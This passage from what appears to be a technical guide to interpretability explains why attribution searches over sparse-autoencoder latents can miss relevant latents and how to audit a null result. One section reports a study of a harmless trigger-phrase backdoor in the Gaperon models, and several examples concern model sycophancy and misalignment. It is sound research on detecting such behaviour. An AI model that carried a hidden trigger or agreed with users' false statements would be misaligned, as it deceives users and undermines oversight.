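The correlations for the two Gemma models are far below the 0.9996 or better that Zhang and Wang found for latents in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma, the gradient usually predicted the direction of the effect, but it predicted the size much less reliably.

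These results support using attribution to choose latents for an intervention, but they also explain why it is a poor way to find concepts that a model represents but doesn't use. The score is accurate because it measures only a latent's own effect on the output and ignores other associations between the two. A latent that perfectly tracks whether a statement is false should therefore score near zero on prompts where falsehood doesn't affect the answer. To find it, a researcher needs activation statistics, such as whether the latent is active on false statements and inactive on true ones, even though such statistics are a poor guide to intervention.

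### Latents that track the input

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* calculated its input and output scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The input score compares the 20 vocabulary tokens closest to a latent's decoder direction with the tokens that activate it. The output score measures the highest probability the model gives any of those 20 tokens when the researchers strongly amplify the latent on the neutral phrase "In my experience".

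Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

Two examples show the difference. A latent in layer 22, whose closest tokens are forms of "hair", had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. A latent in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Mild steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

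The second example also shows that the model can use a latent that has a low output score. The "primary" latent made "school" more likely, but the output score didn't reflect this because it is based only on the latent's own closest tokens. An attribution search whose metric compared "school" with another word could give this latent a high score, just as the French latent scored high once the metric concerned language.

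The paper's main practical claim is that discarding latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. The table gives its results for Gemma-2-9B on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods:

| Latents used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Figures published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, in the paper's own runs | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

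The gain is two- to three-fold relative to the published figures. It is 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31 relative to the paper's own runs without the filter, so something other than the choice of latents accounts for much of the gain over the published figures.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from several steering methods and tasks. Selecting the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice. Latents whose directions were similar to that of a concept probe tended to steer about equally well, so a ranking that keeps only a few of them leaves out usable latents.

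### What paired completions cancel

The choice of completions can hide a latent, just as the choice of metric can. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the scores for paired completions, a latent that has almost the same effect on both ranks low, even if that effect is strong.

Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a risky plan. One completion sympathises and then endorses the plan, and the other sympathises and then advises against it. With OpenAI's sign convention, a positive score means that the latent made the completion more likely:

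| Latent | Score on the endorsement | Score on the warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants approval | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Enthusiastic tone | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The latent for wanting approval contributes far more to both completions than the latent for tone, but it ranks well below it because the ranking uses the difference between the two completions' scores. That order is right for explaining why the model endorsed the plan rather than warning against it, but wrong for explaining why the model responded to the user's feelings at all, which may be what makes endorsements possible. A researcher can recover such latents by also reading the two scores separately.

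The pairs also restrict which prompts enter the search. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used prompts that sometimes led to one kind of completion and sometimes to the other. If a latent affects the model so strongly on some prompts that it always misbehaves, those prompts produce no acceptable completion and are excluded, which leaves only prompts where the latent's effect was weak enough for the outcome to vary.

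### Completions the model did not write

Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise against writing the missing completion by hand or taking it from another model. They consider attribution best suited to on-policy completions, which the model itself has sampled. Attribution estimates which latents caused a completion, and a model's latents did not cause text that came from elsewhere. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report no experiment comparing the two kinds of completion.

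Off-policy text could distort the ranking in one way through the form of the gradient. For each token of a completion, the slope of the log-probability with respect to that token's own logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave the token. The slope is therefore 0.1 for a token that the model gave a probability of 0.9, but 0.999 for a word that a researcher wrote and the model gave a probability of 0.001. A few unusual words can thus supply most of the gradient for a completion. Latents for spelling, tone or formality may then fill the top of the ranking, with a latent for the behaviour much lower.

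On-policy completions have the opposite weakness, because tokens to which the model assigns a probability close to 1 contribute very little gradient (see the section on saturation). Also, if a model never corrects a false statement, there is no on-policy correction to compare with its agreement.

### What could cause an output and what did

Ranking latents by gradient alone shows which ones could cause an output, rather than which ones did. It can include latents that attribution misses because they are inactive, like the latent for false statements in the Sydney example. But it cannot find a latent that is active but unused. The French latent has a gradient of zero for "7" against "8" whether or not it is active, so ranking by gradient and ranking by attribution both put it at the bottom.

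In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) shows that a latent can be the closest match to a feature's direction and still never be active when that feature is present. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers, then matched each of the 22 well-represented features to the latent whose decoder direction was closest to the feature's direction or its opposite. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

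Some of these cases arise because the toy model stores two features as opposite directions along one line. Activations cannot be negative, so a latent that points towards the first feature is active only when that feature is present. Ablating the latent on inputs with the second feature therefore has exactly zero effect, but a researcher can steer the second feature through the latent by moving in the opposite direction. Bal found five such pairs. A gradient ranking would include these latents if it used the size of the slope and ignored the sign.

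A toy model can show that this happens, but it can't show how often. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a closely matching latent, and one of those showed the same lack of effect under ablation. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### Detection and control in a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a rare trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. When a particular Latin phrase follows an English prompt, the model continues in French, while a different phrase makes it continue in German.

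In the study's 8-billion-parameter model, one latent in the attention output at layer 15 distinguished prompts with the French trigger from other text almost perfectly but did not control the response to the trigger. Steering with the leading latents from the same dictionary produced French in at most 1 per cent of continuations, and ablating them on prompts with the trigger did not reduce the amount of French. In the residual stream at the same layer, however, steering with one latent produced French on 89 per cent of prompts without the trigger, and ablating the selected latents reduced French from 82 to 3 per cent on prompts with the trigger.

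Antoun and colleagues also computed attribution scores for residual-stream latents, using the total logit of up to 20 French tokens minus the total for six common English words. They called a latent a driver if it ranked among the top 20 on at least half of 50 prompts. Three latents at layer 31, the last layer, met this threshold, ranking in the top 20 on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts. Steering with them produced French at most 3 per cent of the time. Ablating all three slightly increased how often the model produced French, from 71 to 77 per cent.

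They interpret these latents as signs of a choice the model has already made. By the last layer, the trigger has taken effect, and the latents help produce the next French word without determining the language of the continuation. On this reading, the attribution scores were accurate for the single-token metric, but that metric was a poor substitute for the behaviour, which the researchers measured over as many as 64 tokens.

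However, the test was too lenient to show that these latents had unusually large scores. The researchers trained the dictionaries with a target of one active latent per token. Inactive latents score zero, so if a dictionary came close to that target, almost any latent active on the last token would have reached the top 20. This may be why 81 per cent of all the latents they examined counted as drivers.

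The metric is also flawed because it uses 20 French tokens and only six English ones. Adding 1 to every logit raises the metric by 14 without changing any probability, so a latent could score well without favouring French. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a detector latent can lack control than that a latent with a high attribution score can lack it.

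## How to test a search that found nothing

When an attribution search finds nothing, a researcher can test each assumption behind the claim that the latent is absent. Most of these tests take far fewer model runs than measuring every latent in the dictionary.

| Check | Premise it tests | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effects of active latents, all or a random sample | Scores are accurate | One run per latent | Latents that matter only together |
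| Group ablations | The latent has an effect of its own | One run per group | Effects that cancel within a group |
| A baseline from contrasting prompts | The latent is active | One new search | Latents inactive on both sets of prompts |
| Replacing the latents and the reconstruction error separately | The effect passes through latents | Three runs per prompt | What the error contains |
| Other metrics and prompts | The model uses the concept here | One new search each | Uses that nobody thought to test |
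| Positive control | The researcher reads far enough and recognises the latent | One new search | Targets harder to find than the control |
| Activation contrast or probe, then steering | None: it looks for the latent directly | Labelled text, then generated completions | Latents that only accompany the concept |

The table leaves out exact measurement of the top-ranked latents, because it cannot reveal a false negative.

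### Measuring every active latent

With a zero baseline, a researcher needs exact runs only for the active latents. Kramár and colleagues point out that this may make exact measurement practical again. In some early dictionaries, 10 to 20 latents were active at each token, compared with 500 neurons in the layer.

A 50-token prompt with 100 active latents at each token has at most 5,000 latent-token pairs to measure. Zhang and colleagues needed about 0.009 seconds per exact measurement for attention heads in Qwen3-8B, running 16 at a time. At that rate, measuring all 5,000 pairs would take 45 seconds, and the researcher would no longer need to rely on the gradient for that prompt.

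The same sweep over 1,000 prompts would take 12.5 hours, or more with longer prompts or larger models. Steering takes even longer, because inactive latents must be tested too and each test requires generating whole completions. In these cases, a researcher has to test a sample or combine latents into groups.

### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a researcher steers with 3,000 latents drawn at random from a dictionary of two million, and none of them changes the behaviour. If a share q of all latents were effective, the chance of drawing none of them would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when q is about 0.001. The researcher can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.1 per cent of the latents are effective, but that could still be about 2,000 latents.

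Lowering that number takes far larger samples:

| Effective latents in the dictionary | Random latents to test for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 518,000 |
| 1 | 1,900,000 |

A random sample can show that effective latents are rare, but it gives almost no evidence about whether any exist. In a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, Wang and colleagues found ten that strongly control misalignment. A random sample of 3,000 would have had a 1.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

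If the researcher ablates latents instead of steering with them, most of a random sample is wasted. Suppose 6,000 of the two million latents are active on at least one prompt. A random 3,000 from the whole dictionary would include only about nine of these, and ablating the rest would have no effect because they are already inactive. If the 3,000 were drawn from the active latents instead, finding no effect would rule out five or more effective latents with the same confidence.

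The test also needs a threshold for "no effect". A grader who reads 50 completions per latent cannot detect a change of one percentage point, so the bound covers only latents with effects large enough to detect.

### Ablating latents in groups

Group ablation removes several latents in one run, so 6,000 active latents can all be tested in 100 runs of 60 latents each. If the latents' effects are additive and have the same sign, a group whose removal changes nothing contains no latent that matters. Group ablation can also reveal redundant latents if a group contains enough of them.

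Kramár and colleagues describe a version that splits promising groups into three and tests the parts. If only one component mattered, finding it among N would take about 3 log₃ N runs, or 24 for 6,000 latents.

Effects within a group can cancel, which makes a zero result less informative. A latent with an effect of −0.3 goes unnoticed if its group also contains one with an effect of +0.3. Drawing new random groups usually separates such a pair, since two given latents share a group of 60 only about 1 per cent of the time. Many small effects are harder to handle. If the other 59 latents have effects of about 0.03 with random signs, their sum is typically about 0.23, almost enough to hide the −0.3. Smaller groups reduce this noise but require more runs.

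Large groups can also raise false alarms, because removing hundreds of latents together may damage the model in ways unrelated to the concept.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

Kramár and colleagues combined their repairs for saturated attention and cancelling paths in a method called AtP\*. Because it can still miss components, they added a diagnostic that uses random groups to estimate how large a missed effect could be:

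1. Rank the components by score, measure the exact effects of those at the top, and set them aside.
2. Pick a pair of prompts at random, and put each remaining component into a subset with a small probability p.
3. Patch the whole subset in one run and record the change in the metric.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For each component, subtract the average change in runs without it from the average change in runs with it. If effects add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect.
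6. Find the smallest effect size θ that the data rule out for every remaining component at the chosen confidence level.

Step 6 uses Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups whose variances may differ. Here the test assumes an effect of at least θ and looks for evidence against it, whereas a t-test usually assumes no effect and looks for evidence of one. Noisy data therefore give a high bound rather than false reassurance. The component with the weakest evidence sets the bound, so the bound needs no further correction for the number of components.

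Suppose 5,900 latents remain after step 1, the researcher has 200 pairs of prompts, and p is 1 per cent. After 20,000 runs, each latent has been in about 200 subsets. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, each latent's estimate has a standard error of about 0.007. If the largest estimate is 0.026, the 95 per cent bound is 0.026 + 1.65 × 0.007, or about 0.038. An exact measurement of every latent on every pair would take 1.18 million runs.

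Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 components and calculated bounds at confidence levels of 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent. In one test, the ranking had missed a component with a sizeable effect, and the diagnostic found the size of that effect fairly early. In another, which covered many prompts, there was no large effect to find, and the bound kept falling with more runs. This test needed far fewer runs than measuring the 1,024 components exactly on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues did not try the diagnostic on SAE latents.

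The t-test assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed and not skewed, which was usually true when they checked. They suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the data, as a safer but slower alternative.

The more serious assumption is that effects are additive. When components interact in pairs, a component's estimate is off by p times the sum of its interactions. A small p keeps this error small, and values above 3 per cent performed worse in early tests. But a small p also makes the diagnostic miss nearly all redundancy. Suppose two latents have no effect when removed separately but lower the metric by 1 when removed together. With p at 1 per cent, the diagnostic estimates each latent's effect as −0.01. A low bound therefore rules out a large effect from a single latent, but several latents could still share one.

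The diagnostic also averages signed effects over prompts, so a latent's positive and negative effects can cancel.

### Learning the errors from a few exact runs

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact measurements of some components to correct the scores of the rest. On a single prompt, it makes 256 exact measurements per layer. To choose a pilot sample of 64 components, it sorts all the components by the size of their scores into eight equal groups and draws eight from each. The other 192 measurements go to the components with the largest scores outside the pilot. The method then adds the pilot's median error to every unmeasured score.

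Zhang and colleagues compared this with using the same computing time on only the highest-scoring components. In Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error by 17 per cent on the names task, 26 per cent on factual statements and 20 per cent on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B, where the 256 measurements covered only 1 per cent of a layer's neurons.

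A second version learns from earlier prompts which attention heads tend to have large errors, then measures those heads on new prompts. This calibration is only worthwhile in a long analysis. In analyses of 100 prompts, measuring more of the highest-scoring heads always worked better. In a projected analysis of 10,000 prompts on the names task, learning from exact measurements lowered the error by 12 per cent in Qwen3-8B with 16 measurements per prompt, but raised it by 29 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

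A method can lower the average error without reducing the number of false negatives. On a single prompt, Guided-AP adds the same number to every unmeasured score, so it cannot pick out one component that the gradient missed. Guided-AP and the simpler method both already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. In one test across prompts, a variant that learned from curvature estimates reduced the error by 11 per cent, but its success rate at finding the ten largest effects fell from 99.2 to 97.0 per cent.

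The pilot is more useful for checking a null result, because it includes components with low scores. If none of its 64 errors is large, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 4.6 per cent of the components have large errors. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, up to about 650 could still have large errors.

Zhang and colleagues also showed why the sample has to include low scores. When they calculated the median error from the 256 highest-scoring neurons instead, adding it to the other scores made the results worse in eight of nine settings and almost doubled the error on the names task in Gemma. Accurate scores at the top of a ranking are therefore weak evidence of accurate scores further down, where a missed latent would be.

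### Choosing which latents to measure

Exact runs reveal more errors if a researcher can predict which scores are wrong. Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component and correcting only those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold. On the names task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97 per cent of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28 per cent of the computation. With a threshold of 0.3, their method corrected 7 per cent of components in Pythia-410M, which reduced the median error by 10 per cent, and 19 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, which reduced it by 30 per cent.

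Once a latent has been flagged, an exact run makes more sense than a second-order correction. In timings by Zhang and colleagues, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the products one at a time and the measurements in batches.

A check that takes less compute compares each latent's slope at its current value with its slope at the baseline. One extra backward pass, with every latent in the layer set to its baseline, gives the baseline slopes for all of them. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5, a baseline of zero, and slopes of −0.01 at its current value and −0.4 at the baseline. The two slopes give scores of +0.05 and +2, so the latent is worth an exact run even though its original score is negligible.

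The researcher can rank latents by the absolute difference between their two scores and measure them in that order. Ranking by the ratio would fill the list with latents whose scores are both tiny. This method fails if the metric is flat at both ends, so the researcher should reserve some runs for randomly chosen latents.

### Searching for a latent known to matter

A positive control runs the same search on a case where the right answer is known. For example, a researcher looking for new causes of misalignment in GPT-4o could first check that the search returns the persona latents that OpenAI found. If it misses them, its failure to find anything else is only weak evidence that there is nothing else to find. The control also tests whether the person reading the list of returned latents can recognise a relevant one, provided that they don't know which latent is the control.

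A control that is easy to find can give false confidence. Attribution missed one important head on the names task in GPT-2, but a control chosen at random from the 20 heads with the largest effects in Zhang and Wang's test would have passed 95 per cent of the time. It is better to use several controls that resemble the missing latent in layer, typical activation and rarity.

A researcher can also test the search's sensitivity by raising a latent's activation on every prompt until it changes the metric by a known amount, then repeating the search. If the search finds the latent when its effect is 0.5 but misses it at 0.2, a null result cannot rule out effects of 0.2. This control cannot show whether a latent the original search missed is active or whether the model uses it, because the researcher has guaranteed both for the raised latent.

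### Testing the dictionary, the metric and the prompts

Three exact runs per prompt show how much of the effect the dictionary covers. The researcher replaces the whole activation vector with its value from a second prompt in the first run, only the latents in the second, and only the reconstruction error in the third. If the metric changes by −4.0, −1.4 and −2.3, most of the effect passes through the error, and a list of latents cannot explain that part. The remaining −0.3 comes from interactions between the latents and the error. These results include the effects of curvature, which a gradient-based split leaves out.

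Replacing all the latents together is also the largest possible group ablation. If it changes nothing, then either the latents have no effect on this comparison, their effects cancel one another, or the error preserves the same information and masks their effect.

Repeating the search with other metrics and baselines takes little computation, but the method may be less accurate in the new setting. Kramár and colleagues usually replaced a component's value on the original prompt with its value from a second prompt. When they did the reverse, restoring a component's original value on the second prompt, their rankings for the names task matched the exact effects notably less well. They have no satisfactory explanation. So even if scores are accurate for removing latents, they may not be accurate for restoring them.

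The number of prompts needed depends on what they are for. Zhang and Wang's estimate of how much the second-order correction reduces error stabilised after 10 to 15 prompts. Finding a rare cause takes many more. If a latent matters on one prompt in 50, a researcher needs 149 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where it matters. Averaging scores across prompts can still hide such a latent, so the researcher should also check the highest scores on each prompt. Kramár and colleagues, for example, saw a few components that responded only to one particular name.

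### Searching again without the behaviour's gradient

A second search is most informative if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two models before using attribution. To search for a concept such as falsehood, a researcher can adapt that comparison to a single model by comparing each latent's activation on statements labelled true and statements labelled false. The researcher can also train a probe on the activation vectors and find the latents closest to its direction.

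Neither method uses the gradient of the behaviour metric, so saturation and cancelling paths do not affect them. The researcher can also choose statements that make the concept active, even if it was inactive on the prompts that showed the behaviour. Matched pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true help exclude latents that respond to something that merely accompanies falsehood.

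Steering then tests whether the remaining latents can change the behaviour. Even if they can, they may not have affected it on the original prompts. If steering has no effect, that is weak evidence against the latents unless the researcher has tried several strengths and both directions.

### Auditing one null result

Suppose a model agrees with false statements when users sound confident. Researchers study this using 40 prompts and a dictionary of two million latents for one middle layer. Of these latents, 6,000 are active on at least one prompt. The metric is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and the baseline is zero. The researchers inspect the 100 latents with the largest attribution scores, find none about falsehood, and conclude that the dictionary has no latent for it.

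The table follows an invented audit of that conclusion. "Effect" means the average size of the change in the metric.

| Step | Result | Strongest claim the step permits |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | Nothing about falsehood in the top 100 | The researchers recognised no latent for falsehood among the 100 largest scores |
| Five positive controls | The search finds the four with effects of 0.4 or more and misses one with an effect of 0.2 | An active, recognisable latent for falsehood with an effect well above 0.4 would probably have appeared |
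| Exact runs on all 6,000 active latents | No latent outside the top 100 has an effect above 0.1 | No such latent changes the metric by more than 0.1 on average when removed alone |
| Groups of 60, redrawn five times | No group without a top-100 latent has an effect above 0.3 | The groups tested show no large shared effect, though one spread over many groups remains possible |
| Values from prompts where the model corrects the user | Whole vector −2.0, latents −1.5, error −0.4 | Most of this layer's contribution to the difference between agreeing and correcting passes through latents |
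| New search with those values as the baseline | Latent L, inactive on the original prompts, ranks third | Switching on L might make the model less likely to agree |
| Contrast on 1,000 labelled statements | L is active on 80% of false statements and 3% of true ones | The dictionary contains a latent that tracks falsehood on these statements |
| Steering with L at its usual activation | Agreement falls from 90% to 35% of replies | Activating L makes the model much less likely to agree on these prompts |

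All the scores were correct, but the original conclusion was wrong. L was inactive on the 40 prompts, so removing it had no effect, and neither the exact runs nor the groups could have found it. Those two tests took the most computation, with up to 240,000 runs for the single latents alone, or about 36 minutes at the speed measured for Qwen3-8B. The new baseline revealed L with only 40 more prompts.

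If the researchers had also found nothing with the new baseline and the labelled statements, they could have claimed that no single latent in this dictionary reliably separates these true and false statements. To decide whether the model represents the difference, they would still have needed to train a probe on the activation vectors. High accuracy on new topics would suggest that the information is spread over several latents or left in the reconstruction error. Low accuracy would show only that this kind of probe failed at this layer, and another layer could still carry the information.
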